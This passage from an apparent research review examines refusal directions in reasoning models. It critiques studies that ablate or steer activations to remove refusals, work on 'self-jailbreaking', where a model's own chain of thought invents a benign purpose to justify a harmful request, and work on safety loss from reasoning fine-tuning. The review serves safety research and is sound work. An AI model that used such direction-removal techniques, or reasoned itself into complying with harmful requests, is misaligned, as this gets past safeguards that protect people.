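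There are two versions of the refusal direction. The prompt direction uses the average activation over the template tokens between the request and the chain of thought. A request counted as refused if at least 80% of its 25 answers scored below 0.2, and as answered if at least 80% scored above 0.8. The chain direction uses the average activation over every token of the chain, and compares chains whose five answers all scored below 0.2 with chains whose five answers all scored above 0.8. The same request can supply chains of both kinds, so the two groups are better matched by topic than in the prompt direction. But chains that end in refusal tend to dwell on law and ethics, so the chain direction may partly reflect that vocabulary.

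They removed each direction at every layer and every token while the model wrote a new chain of thought and a new answer. The first three columns of figures below show the share of 487 held-out requests that each model refused. An average score below 0.4 counts as a refusal. The last two columns show the average score on 24 hard requests that all four models refused without intervention.

| | Refused, no intervention | Refused, prompt direction ablated | Refused, chain direction ablated | Hard requests, prompt direction ablated | Hard requests, chain direction ablated |
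|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% | 0.56 | 0.52 |

By the refusal rates, ablation works nearly as well as it does in chat models. The scores on the hard requests are less impressive, since complete success would give an average close to 1. With the chain direction ablated, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.48, and no set of scores between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation above 0.5. Its answers must have been mostly near 0 or near 1. Ablation seems to have made it comply about half the time, and a request with an average of 0.5 no longer counts as refused under the 0.4 threshold. This probably accounts for most of the difference between the two measures. (The researchers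 also picked the layer for each direction using some of the held-out requests, which flatters the results slightly.)

Neither direction is consistently better. In the distilled Llama, the chain direction works far better on the hard requests, but in the distilled Qwen, the prompt direction does better. This difference is hard to explain by the Llama's outcomes being decided inside the chain, because the Qwen responds to the same openings.

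GPT-OSS-20B scored only 0.56 mainly because 40% of its runs never finished when the prompt direction was ablated. In those runs, the chain of thought repeated itself or turned into gibberish, and they scored 0. The runs that finished averaged about 0.94, so few of them were ordinary refusals.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports much weaker control over the same model. Ablating a prompt direction turned only 4% of held-out refusals into answers, and ablating a direction averaged over the chain of thought stopped refusals only by making the output incoherent. Incoherent answers would not score highly on the StrongREJECT rubric, so incoherence can't explain Yamaguchi and colleagues' high scores. The two results must differ because of how each study built, placed or scored its direction. A single recipe worked in all 13 chat models, so this disagreement is a reason to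 think that control is less dependable in GPT-OSS.

Within each reasoning model, the prompt and chain directions generally have a low cosine similarity. Yamaguchi and colleagues take this as a sign that several directions contribute to refusal, which is plausible because both directions work. But the low similarity could also arise because the two vectors come from different tokens, as with Llama-3.1, and here also from different comparisons.

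Ablation reduced general ability more in these models than in chat models. With the chain direction removed, scores on three sets of hard mathematics, science and reasoning problems typically fell by 5 to 30% in relative terms, with two exceptions. For example, a model that used to solve 60% of the problems would solve between 42% and 57%. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that one direction does not separate refusal from general ability as cleanly as in a chat model. Length may contribute, because slightly disturbing every token has more chances to derail a chain of thousands of tokens than a typical chat answer of a few hundred. It would help to know how much ablating the prompt direction lowers scores, since that direction is less likely to have picked up general features of the reasoning style.

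### Holding the text fixed while changing the activations

In these ablation runs, the model wrote a new chain of thought with the direction ablated, so a harmful answer could come from the changed activations, the changed text, or both. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

They computed a difference in means between 100 harmful requests that the model refuses and 100 harmless ones, at the last template token before the chain of thought. They computed a second vector at the end of the chain. To steer the model away from refusal, they subtracted a multiple of one of these vectors at a single layer. They tested this on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, all of which the model refuses without steering.

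| Vector subtracted | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| From before the chain | Original | 39% |
| From the end of the chain | Original | 43% |
| From before the chain | Removed | 70% |
| From before the chain | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| None | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

For the last row, they switched the steering off and gave the model the chain that it had written under steering, so that only the text carried over. (The paper's abstract calls the 48% a share of the effect. According to its results table it is the share of requests answered, which makes it about half of the 94%.)

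Steering alone gives 39%, the rewritten text alone gives 48%, and the two together give 94%, close to their sum of 87%. A simple model produces roughly this pattern. Suppose refusal beats compliance by some margin on each request, and the margins are spread evenly from 0 to 10. If steering lowers every margin by 3.9, it flips 39% of the requests, and if the permissive rewritten text lowers every margin by 4.8, it flips 48%. Together they lower every margin by 8.7 and flip 87%.

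Yang and colleagues conclude that the activations and the chain jointly encode refusal. The text can affect the answer only through the activations it produces when the model reads it, so it may be safer to describe them as two routes to one decision than as two places that store it. Both routes clearly have a substantial effect in this model. Steering with the original chain held fixed leaves most refusals in place, so a researcher who tested only that condition would have concluded that the direction has modest control. The 94% comes from letting the direction influence what the model writes. Yang and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier work by Yamaguchi's group, in which intervening while the model wrote its chain made compliance much more common.

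The result of removing the chain is harder to interpret. Compliance under steering rose from 39% to 70% without the chain, and Yang and colleagues infer that the original chain counteracts the steering. But they don't report how often the model complies when the chain is empty and there is no steering. This model learned always to think before answering, so an empty chain is unfamiliar and might change its refusals in either direction. If it complied with 30% of requests with an empty chain and without steering, steering would add about 40 points, the same as with the original chain. If it still refused everything, their inference would be sound. Latif and colleagues found fewer unsafe answers from Qwen3 models with thinking off, which makes the second case more likely, though Qwen3's developers trained it to work with thinking on or off.

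The 48% also needs a control, because all 100 requests are ones the model refused after a single chain, which it wrote by always taking the most probable token. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that different chains for the same request often lead this model to different outcomes. Some of the refusals would therefore probably turn into answers after any fresh chain, even one written without steering. Swapping in fresh, unsteered chains would show how much of the 48% comes from the steering.

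The original chains also vary in how much they support refusal. Yang and colleagues print two examples in which steering succeeded with the original chain in place. In both, the chain already contained lengthy work on the harmful task, though one ended with a decision against it. If these are typical, the 39% may be mostly requests whose original chains were already permissive, and the direction would have even less influence when the chain firmly supports refusal.

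A version of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, determined which responses counted as answers. It agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 test responses. Phrase matching agreed on 68% and missed nearly two thirds of the refusals, so the reasoning model evidently refuses in wording that lists of stock phrases don't cover. Classification errors of this size could explain the gap between 39% and 43%, but the gap between 39% and 94% is far too large for that. Each figure is the best result over many layers, and the best layer may differ between rows.

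The 94% looks surprising next to the average score of only 0.29 that Yamaguchi and colleagues found on the hard requests, using the prompt direction in the same model. The tests and judges differ, and so do the interventions. Subtraction can push activations further than ablation does. The vectors also contrast different things. Subtracting the harmful-minus-harmless vector may make the model process a harmful request as a harmless one, and it would then write the sort of chain it writes for ordinary tasks. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues noticed that unsteered chains stressed ethical reasons and steered ones left them out, but they didn't check this across all the samples or test whether those passages cause the refusals.

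### Harm, refusal and trust in the chain

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, separates harmfulness from refusal in GPT-OSS-120B, the larger version of the 20B model. The researchers steered the model along several directions and replaced the start of its chain of thought with text they chose. They identified three vectors.

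The harmfulness vector captures how harmful the request seems before any deliberation. Steering along it shifts behaviour smoothly, but strong steering damages the model's abilities. The refusal vector separates refused from answered requests better than the other two vectors do, but steering along it mostly makes the model deliberate endlessly. This resembles the 40% of GPT-OSS-20B runs that never finished. Choosing a vector by how well it classifies requests would therefore have selected one that controls refusal poorly, which is again the gap between expression and control.

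The third vector, which the paper calls mismatch, tracks whether the chain of thought is consistent with the prompt. Steering against it makes the model follow its chain of thought and comply at once, while steering along it makes the model question its own reasoning and loop. Combining this vector with a harmless-looking chain of thought produced compliance on requests that the model had refused under either intervention alone, and caused less unintended damage than steering along the refusal vector. The authors conclude that the outcome depends on an early impression of harm, the written reasoning, and a mechanism that determines whether the reasoning can override that impression.

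If R1-Distill-Llama-8B has a similar mechanism, the margins may not simply add. Yang and colleagues paired steered activations with an unsteered chain, and unsteered activations with a steered chain. Both pairings contain the kind of inconsistency that the mismatch vector tracks. The model might then have given the text less weight than usual, and both 39% and 48% would partly reflect that reduction. Nearly every refusal disappeared only when both the activations and the chain were steered. But GPT-OSS-120B was trained extensively to reason about safety policies, and a small distilled model may have no such mechanism.

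### Relocation, and the missing comparison with the base model

In a reasoning model, the outcome of a contested request can stay open past the point where it would have been settled in a chat model. This shift happens only for some requests, and in the distilled Llama it is often just one sentence long. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) finds that activations at the first thinking token already predict the final outcome well, which can be true on average even if sampling decides the close cases. Even when the outcome settles early in the text, the refusal signal inside the model need not stay constant, since in some models it drops late.

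"Relocation" implies that control of refusal was somewhere else earlier in a model's training. The 7B and 8B distilled models don't descend from any chat model, so for them the word describes only a difference from chat models outside their lineage. Qwen3-8B allows a fairer test because users can switch its thinking off. One could ablate the same prompt direction with thinking on and off, and see whether the direction controls refusal better when the model has to answer immediately.

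The two smaller-model studies and the GPT-OSS-120B paper don't report comparing their refusal directions with ones from the corresponding base models. Ablation should reduce the distilled Llama's refusals whether they come from pretraining or from R1's text, so the ablation results can't show which.

The comparison is feasible for the Llama model because *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* has already extracted a refusal direction from its parent, Llama-3.1-8B. Reasoning models also make it possible to avoid the mismatched prompts that made the chat comparisons hard to interpret. A chain of thought is ordinary text, so researchers could give the base model and the distilled model identical requests and chains, compute both chain directions at the same tokens, and ablate each direction in the distilled model. If ablating the base model's direction reduced refusal about as much as ablating the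 distilled model's own, distillation would mostly have connected refusal to a direction the base model already had.

The closest existing work trains models to reason about safety. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B on the same requests, with and without written reasons for each decision to answer or refuse. In all three families, plain fine-tuning and preference optimisation produced refusal directions more similar to each other than to the reasoning version's. In Llama and Qwen, the gap between activations on harmful and harmless prompts, relative to the activations' overall size, rose gradually through the layers of the reasoning version instead of peaking in the middle.

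Training on written reasoning can turn the refusal direction further than the same training without it. But GPT-4o wrote the reasoning used in this training specifically to justify safety decisions, while R1's traces mostly concern other tasks. The researchers also compared only the direction's orientation with that of the base model's direction, and didn't transfer the base direction into the trained models to test whether it still controls refusal.

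Steering the trained models with their own refusal directions gave results in Gemma that support the idea that written reasoning can amplify an intervention. Steering towards refusal, at the layers where harmful and harmless prompts differ most, lowered the harmful-response rate by 18.8 percentage points in the version that writes out its reasoning and by 8 points in the version that doesn't. The two versions were steered at different layers, so some of the difference may not be due to the written reasoning.

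## What reasoning training on harmless data does to a chat model's harm and compliance directions

Unlike the distilled 7B and 8B models, s1.1-7B can show how reasoning training affects a model's existing refusals. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a safety-trained chat model, on 1,000 examples of reasoning about science, mathematics and puzzles. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) found that the harmful-response rate rose from under 5% in the original model to 80% in s1.1-7B, although the training data contained nothing harmful. They also compared the two models' activations along directions for compliance and perceived harm.

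### Why one vector is not enough

A harmful-minus-harmless projection can drop because the model detects harm less strongly, or because it still detects harm but refuses less. Suppose a model stores harmfulness in one number and refusal in another, with harmless prompts at (0, 0) and harmful ones at (5, 4). The harmful prompts then have a projection of 6.4 onto the difference in means. If training lowers the refusal number from 4 to 1, the projection onto the same direction falls to 4.5. It also falls to 4.5 if training instead lowers the harmfulness number from 5 to 2.6.

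Zhao and colleagues separated the two by using prompts on which a chat model makes mistakes. They computed one mean activation for harmful requests that the model refused, $\mu_R$, and another for harmless requests that it answered, $\mu_A$. They then scored the mistakes, which were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_R) - \cos(h, \mu_A)$$

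The answered harmful requests mostly had positive scores at the end of the instruction and negative scores at the end of the template, which is why the two directions come from different tokens.

Training can also change whether a model refuses with little effect on its internal representation of harmfulness, as Zhao and colleagues found when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. A detector built on that representation still worked after the fine-tuning, and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals) it did about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B or better. Unlike reasoning training, though, this fine-tuning directly trained the models not to refuse.

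### Building the two directions

Yong and Bach extracted both directions from the Qwen parent, which follows system prompts better than s1.1-7B does. They used five pairs of opposing system prompts and 100 questions from XSTest, a test of excessive refusal with questions such as how to kill a Python process.

To find the compliance direction, the researchers used pairs of system prompts, one instructing the model always to help and the other always to decline. They kept only the responses that followed the system prompt, averaged the activations over all response tokens, and subtracted the mean for refusals from the mean for compliant answers. For the perceived-harmfulness direction, the model had to label each question safe or unsafe, and the system prompts specified which label to give. The researchers computed both directions at every layer.

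The same questions appear on both sides of each subtraction, so the effect of topic mostly cancels out. The compliance direction should therefore be roughly a refusal direction with its sign reversed. The meaning of the harmfulness direction is less certain, because a model instructed to call everything unsafe might represent the label it has to write rather than a judgement of the question.

The harmfulness and compliance directions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, and they behave differently in a test modelled on Zhao and colleagues' work. The researchers asked the model to help classify whether a harmful request could cause harm. Subtracting the compliance direction made the model refuse to help, while subtracting the harmfulness direction made it answer that the request was safe.

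### Before the first word of reasoning

Yong and Bach projected the last prompt token of 313 harmful requests onto the compliance direction in both models. In the later layers, the parent's projections are strongly negative and s1.1-7B's are strongly positive. The earlier layers differ much less. The models therefore already differ before s1.1-7B writes any reasoning.

The change may not be a loss of refusal. s1.1-7B begins its response with a chain of thought, which often restates the task and starts working on it. That resembles the start of a compliant answer, so the projection may have risen for every prompt, including harmless ones. The comparison covers only harmful requests, so it can't rule this out. If harmless requests moved by the same amount, the refusal signal would be intact and only the offset would have changed.

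The sign of a projection also depends on which tokens the direction is computed from. Harmful requests have negative projections, as if they were safe, when the harmfulness direction is computed from response tokens, but both models' projections are highly positive when it is computed from prompt tokens. Zero is evidently not a natural boundary between harmful and harmless, and the difference between two models' projections on the same vector is better evidence than the sign of either.

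The evidence that recognition of harm survives is stronger, although Yong and Bach's own test is weak. Their reasoning models labelled 95 to 99% of the harmful requests unsafe, but a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues also tested harmless prompts in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026). They fine-tuned the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 10,000 reasoning examples and trained linear classifiers to tell 300 harmful prompts from 300 harmless ones. Accuracy was about 98% before and after the fine-tuning. They trained a new classifier for each model, so this shows that the information is still there, though not necessarily along the same direction.

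### When the model supplies its own excuse

Yong and Bach use "self-jailbreaking" for a chain of thought that justifies complying with a harmful request without any prompting from the user. Typically it includes an assumption that the user is a researcher or that the request is for a story, when nothing in the prompt suggests either. In over 85% of such cases, the chain of thought also describes the request as harmful or illegal. The training data for s1.1 didn't contain the usual phrases for these excuses.

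To measure the effect of such a sentence, the researchers kept the chain of thought up to that point and had the model rewrite the sentence until GPT-5 no longer classed it as an excuse. They did this for 102 cases they had labelled by hand and measured how far each sentence moved the two projections.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | 3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
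| Rewritten sentence | −0.2 ± 0.7 | 0.1 ± 0.5 |

The effect is specific to the excuses, and all six types the researchers distinguished move both projections the same way. Speculation about legal exceptions lowers perceived harmfulness least, by 1.9, and assumptions of benign intent lower it most, by 4.1.

This shows that the text changes the projections, but not that the projections change the answer, since a sentence about a harmless purpose would probably lower a harmfulness reading in any model that understood it. The experiment would have been more informative if the researchers had also let each chain finish and compared how often the model refused after the excuse and after its replacement.

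Yong and Bach used steering to test the second step. They waited until s1.1-7B had written an excuse, then added the harmfulness direction at every layer while it wrote the rest. Without steering, about 90% of the outputs scored 3 on a five-point harmfulness scale, meaning an accurate outline with some specific details. Refusals became more common as the steering got stronger. Subtracting the compliance direction at the same point also increased refusals.

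The excuse was already in the text, so steering can't have worked by preventing it. Both vectors came from the chat parent, so the reasoning model's later layers still respond to the parent's directions. These directions therefore survived the training at least in part, even by the strictest of the three meanings of persistence, which is control. But strong enough steering towards "harmful" might cause a refusal regardless of why the model had complied. The researchers don't report steering with a random vector or on harmless requests, either of which would show how specific the effect is.

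When the researchers appended s1.1-7B's excuses to harmful requests, the Qwen parent and chat models in other families also gave harmful answers. The parent was therefore already vulnerable to this kind of argument, and reasoning training produced a model that writes the argument itself. The excuses don't always lead to harmful answers, though. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 examples of safety reasoning in the mixture, which cut its harmful-response rate from 80.2% to 4.9%, but about 37% of the new model's safe outputs still contained an excuse in the chain of thought. The new model's compliance projection at the end of the prompt was lower than s1.1-7B's, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding in R1-Distill-Llama-8B that the activations and the text each contribute to the outcome.

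Excuses also account for only some of the harmful answers. Across the reasoning models that Yong and Bach tested, 20 to 60% of harmful answers followed a chain of thought that contained an excuse. The 80% figure also depends on a low threshold for harm, because any score above 1 counts as harmful and a vague answer with one useful detail scores 2.

### Why harmless reasoning might have this effect

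Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, investigated the style of the reasoning as a possible cause. They fine-tuned eight models on mathematics problems. Training on a set of multi-step word problems raised the harmful-response rate by about 5 percentage points on average. When they replaced the reasoning with a copying task, training on the same problem texts left the rate almost unchanged (−0.05 points).

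They then had GPT-4o-mini edit the worked solutions into two versions. One contained mental shortcuts, such as looking for confirmation of a first idea, relying on familiar rules of thumb, and following instructions only in part, and the other had these removed. Harmful answers became more common in all eight models after training on the shortcuts, and less common in five after training on the cleaned solutions. For Qwen3-4B, the changes were +22.2 and −5.7 points. The solutions were of similar length in both versions, so length doesn't explain the difference.

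An excuse such as "maybe this is for a story" is a shortcut of this kind, because it justifies a first response with an assumption instead of evidence. That could explain why s1.1-7B wrote excuses that its training data didn't contain. Nobody seems to have tested this link by counting the excuses written by models trained on the two versions.

#### Attention to the reasoning

Yan and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B with thinking on and off. With thinking off, the prompt ends with an empty reasoning block. In both modes, harmful and harmless requests were easy to tell apart by their activations. Refused and answered requests were separable in the later layers at the empty block. With thinking on, they overlapped when the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of the chain of thought.

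Certain attention heads, units within a layer's attention step, focused on this empty block as the model began its answer. Removing them lowered the refusal signal more than removing random heads did. The researchers conclude that these heads support refusal by attending less to the reasoning. But they removed the heads only with thinking off, when there was no reasoning to attend to, and measured a projection rather than the model's answers. The result supports a role for the heads in ordinary refusal but provides little evidence about how a real chain of thought weakens it.

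#### Neurons that serve both purposes

The third proposal is that reasoning and safety compete for the same neurons. To find safety neurons, Yan and colleagues compared each harmful request with a reworded version that the model was sure to refuse, and kept the neurons whose activity rose most. Switching off these neurons raised the harmful-response rate by 13.3 points on average and lowered accuracy in mathematics by 18.2 points. Switching off random neurons lowered the harmful-response rate by 2.2 points and accuracy by 7.3, so at least some neurons matter for both safety and reasoning.

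That doesn't show that mathematics training damages safety through these neurons. For this the researchers devised an overlap score. It combines the shrinkage of activations on safety prompts, $\delta_{\text{safe}}$, with their growth on mathematics prompts, $\delta_{\text{math}}$:

$$\mathrm{RAS} = \frac{2\,\delta_{\text{safe}}\,\delta_{\text{math}}}{\delta_{\text{safe}} + \delta_{\text{math}}}$$

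This is a harmonic mean, so it is high only if both of its parts are high. They correlated it with the change in harmful answers across checkpoints from a training run.

| Correlation with the change in harmful answers | OLMo2-1B | Qwen3-4B | Phi3.5-Mini | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap score, safety neurons | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Overlap score, random neurons | 0.68 | −0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
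| Growth on mathematics alone | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.79 |
| Shrinkage on safety prompts alone | 0.48 | −0.46 | 0.61 | −0.31 |

The overlap score does best on average, but growth on mathematics alone does about as well in three of the four models, and in two of them shrinkage on safety prompts has the wrong sign. Anything that increases steadily during training will correlate with a steady increase in harmful answers. With eight checkpoints, a correlation of 0.71 is also barely significant. The table is compatible with both competition for neurons and the simpler explanation that longer training changes everything more.

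### Penalising drift along a safety direction

Zhu and colleagues ran a more direct test on their Qwen2.5-Instruct models by preventing the drift and checking whether refusal survived. After ordinary reasoning training, harmful answers to 300 test prompts rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model. There was no such increase in two training runs on the 14B model or in single runs on Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3 3B. In Gemma, harmful answers fell from 12.7% to 5.0%. So training on harmless reasoning data doesn't always weaken safety, even when a very similar recipe does so in a related model.

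For their safety direction, the researchers paired each of 520 harmful prompts with a fixed refusal and with a compliant reply, and subtracted the mean activations at the last token of the reply. The drift at layer $l$ is the change in activation along the unit vector $\hat s_l$, and the penalty adds its square to the usual training loss:

$$d_l = (h_l^{\text{tuned}} - h_l^{\text{parent}})\cdot \hat s_l, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M} d_l^2$$

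Here $M$ is the set of penalised layers and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. The researchers measured drift on the reasoning examples during training, so the method needs no safety examples beyond those used to find the direction.

With five layers penalised, the 7B model's harmful-response rate fell to 11.3%. The 3B model needed fourteen layers to get back to 10.0%. Scores on the reasoning tests stayed close to the parent models' scores. Taken alone, these results look like good evidence that drift causes the loss, but the other runs on the 3B model complicate that conclusion. Negative drift in this table means movement towards compliance.

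| Penalised layers, 3B model | Mean drift, layers 20–26 | Mean drift, layers 27–35 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.01 | −2.81 | 20.3% |
| 20–21 | −0.94 | −5.37 | 14.3% |
| 20–26 | 0.09 | −3.01 | 18.7% |
| 19–32 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 10.0% |

Penalising only layers 20 and 21 roughly doubled the drift towards compliance in the late layers but reduced harmful answers by six points. If the drift caused the harmful answers, more drift should have produced more of them. That model also lost a good deal of general safety knowledge, so this penalty isn't a useful fix. In the 7B model, extending the penalty from five layers to nine removed nearly all the drift in those layers, yet harmful answers went back up to 19.3%. Zhu and colleagues explain such cases by saying that the drift moves into unpenalised layers, which is possible but makes their account hard to refute.

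The effect of changing the penalty's strength also doesn't fit a simple causal account. On the 3B model, the weakest setting, $\gamma$ = 0.01, gave the fewest harmful answers, 7.7%, while settings of 0.1, 0.5 and 5 gave 18.0%, 10.0% and 13.3%. Each setting had only one training run, so some of this variation may be chance, in which case the main comparisons are uncertain too.

The per-prompt evidence is also ambiguous. Among prompts whose harmfulness score changed, drift and the change in score had rank correlations of 0.48 (3B) and 0.28 (7B). The researchers interpret this as more drift going with more harm, but they don't specify which score they subtracted from which. If they subtracted the earlier score from the later one, the positive correlations mean the reverse, because movement away from refusal counts as negative drift.

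#### What the penalty changed in the answers

The parent models never wrote a marked chain of thought on these prompts. After ordinary reasoning training, the 3B model wrote one for 46% of them and the 7B model for 60%. About 40% of the answers with a chain were harmful, compared with 2 to 4% of those without one. The 14B model, which stayed safe, wrote a chain for only one prompt in 300. The prompts that trigger a chain may differ from those that get an immediate refusal, so the gap may not be due to thinking alone, but nearly all the harmful answers included a chain.

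In the 7B model, the penalty cut the share of answers with a chain of thought from 60% to 18%. Answers that still had one were harmful about as often as before (42%, compared with 39%). Most of the recovery therefore comes from the model thinking less often.

By contrast, the 3B model wrote a reasoning chain for every prompt, and only 10% of its 300 answers were harmful. The other 270 counted as refusals, but 181 of these were repetitive loops, which either ended in a refusal or hit the length limit. Some harmful content appeared in 56 of the loops. Only 89 answers were refusals without a loop.

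The experiment shows that a constraint during training can prevent harmful answers, but not that drift along this direction causes them. Any penalty that keeps the model close to its parent might prevent them by making the model reason less or learn the new format badly. Penalizing a random direction, at the same layers and strength, would help test this, but Zhu and colleagues report no such control. They describe their geometry as a local account of the penalty rather than a general causal one.

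#### A decision that may have moved

Zhu and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict, from the end of a harmful prompt, whether the model would refuse. After reasoning training, the classifiers did no better on the 3B and 7B models than always guessing the more common outcome. This was a drop in the classifiers' accuracy, although the paper's introduction describes it as the refusal rate falling to chance. At least three quarters of the answers were still harmless.

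The researchers call this a decision failure rather than a perception failure. The margin was already small in the 3B parent, where accuracy first beat the guessing baseline at layer 18, by 92.3% to 91.7%, or about two prompts in 300. The same result would also appear if training had moved the decision into the chain of thought. The 14B model is consistent with this explanation, since it almost never wrote a chain of thought and a classifier could still predict its refusals after training, with a peak accuracy of 97% against a baseline of 93%.

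### How general the loss is

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with chat baselines on six kinds of behaviour, including safety, bias and privacy. They grouped the models by training method and averaged the results.

| | Chat baselines | SFT on reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral system prompt | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
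| Stereotyped answers, general jailbreak | 1.8% | 6.9% | 11.2% | 8.8% |
| Harmless ethics questions refused | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

Every method makes something worse, but the models don't uniformly become more compliant. Those with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning produce the most toxic text, yet they also refuse most of the harmless ethics questions. A single movement along a compliance direction would have reduced refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Distillation even improved privacy when the prompt included examples of protecting personal data. The distilled models leaked such data in 5.1% of cases, compared with 22.4% for the chat baselines.

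The comparison is less useful for refusal of harmful requests. The paper's main safety result, a fall from 80% to 20%, compares distilled models with chat models. At 1.5B, for example, DeepSeek's distilled model was trained from a base model, so comparing it with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct can't show that reasoning training removed any refusals.

Kini and colleagues suggest that broad drift in what the models write might explain the losses. They measured drift by how much more probable the reasoning model's text is under that model than under the chat baseline. On the ethics questions, drift in the 1.5B models was about 19 for reinforcement learning, 27 for distillation and 410 for supervised fine-tuning, which is the same order as the refusal rates in the table. The explanation fits the toxicity prompts less well, because the distilled model drifted slightly more than the reinforcement-learning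 one (357 and 346), while distilled models were much less toxic on average. The measure sums over every token, so long chains of thought inflate it even when each token is only slightly less probable under the baseline. The researchers present drift as a warning sign rather than a cause.

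## Refusal signals that drop at the end of thinking

Zhu and colleagues' results left open whether reasoning training moves the decision whether to refuse into the chain of thought. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked a refusal score through the whole chain. In many reasoning models that give harmful answers, the score rises during the thinking, stays high, and then drops at the fixed tokens that end it, a drop they call the refusal cliff. They conclude that the models intend to refuse, but something suppresses that intention just before the answer. There is little reason to doubt the drop, but the high score before it may reflect harmful subject matter more than an intention to refuse.

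### A probe trained at the last token

The experiments used open reasoning models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Skywork and Phi families. Some were trained with RLVR and some by distillation, and Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview was trained with both.

The measuring tool is a probe, a linear classifier that takes the activation $h$ at one token of the last layer and turns it into a probability of refusal:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

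Training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. The vector $w$ serves as a refusal direction, but it is learned by fitting labels rather than computed as a difference in means.

Yin and colleagues trained the probe on 256 examples, half of them refusals. For the refusals, they took harmful requests from AdvBench and kept those where a stock phrase such as "I cannot" appeared in the first 32 tokens of the response. For the other half, they took harmless prompts with ordinary answers from UltraChat, a public collection of chat conversations. Each example consisted of the prompt, the chain of thought and the closing tokens, and the probe got the activation at the very last of these tokens, where the answer is about to begin. It classified over 95% of the held-out fifth correctly and carried over well to JailbreakBench. (They also used the held-out examples to choose between versions of the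 probe, which flatters the figure slightly.)

The probe's training set, four fifths of 256 examples, fit into one batch, so five passes over the data meant only five updates. After so few steps from a random start, the weights have probably moved mainly towards the difference between the two groups' means, which would make the probe a noisy version of the difference-in-means vector.

### The rise, the plateau and the fall

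Yin and colleagues then applied the probe to every token of the model's thinking on harmful requests. The score rises early in the chain and stays high until the closing tokens, where it falls sharply. These tokens are the same in every chain, so the fall can't come from anything the model writes there.

The fall appears in many poorly aligned models, those that often answer harmful requests. A model that refuses reliably should end its thinking with a high score, because the probe was trained to recognize an upcoming refusal from the activations at that final token. A working probe should therefore give a low final score when a model is about to comply, but it is surprising that the score was so high earlier.

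The curve's shape comes partly from the score being a probability, which flattens out near 1. If the log-odds $w\cdot h+b$ drop from 8 to 4, the score only moves from 1.00 to 0.98, but another drop of 4 takes it to 0.50. A plateau in the score could therefore hide a long, steady decline in the log-odds. This explains only part of the pattern, since a steady decline would make the score fall at different points in different chains, and the observed fall comes at the closing tokens. Plotting the log-odds instead of the score would show how much of the decline comes earlier.

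The fall is also larger in deeper layers. Yin and colleagues reasonably interpret this as the later layers gradually building up the fall. But activation vectors also get longer from layer to layer. If the same probe scores every layer, longer vectors give more extreme scores, which could by itself make the fall larger in deeper layers.

### What a high score means in the middle of a chain

Every refusal in the probe's training data followed a harmful request, and every answer followed a harmless one. The data therefore contained no answered harmful requests, which are the cases the cliff concerns. A probe could have reached 95% accuracy by detecting harmful subject matter instead of refusal.

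The probe can't have ignored refusal entirely, because then its score would have stayed high at the last token of a harmful request that the model goes on to answer. But its score can still be misleading if it measures a mixture of harmful topic and refusal. Suppose that one number in the activation, $t$, records how strongly the harmful topic is present, and another, $d$, records a decision to refuse. At the last token, the refusals in the training data have $t = d = 1$ and the harmless answers have $t = d = 0$. These examples don't determine how to weight the two numbers, so suppose the probe weights them equally, with log-odds of $4t + 4d - 4$. Refusals then score 0.98 and harmless answers 0.02, while a harmful request that the model will answer has $t = 1$ and $d = 0$ and scores 0.5.

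| | During the thinking | At the last closing token |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides to refuse, then loses the decision | $t$ = 1, $d$ = 1, score 0.98 | $t$ = 1, $d$ = 0, score 0.50 |
| The model never decides to refuse | $t$ = 2, $d$ = 0, score 0.98 | $t$ = 1, $d$ = 0, score 0.50 |

In the second row, the topic is just more prominent while the model is writing about it. Both rows have the same scores, so we can't tell from the cliff alone whether an intention was suppressed or a topic faded.

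The worry is realistic because Zhao and colleagues found that chat models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to suicidal thoughts, likewise treats recognising harm and refusing as separable processes. Self-jailbreaking models often describe a request as harmful and justify answering it in the same chain of thought.

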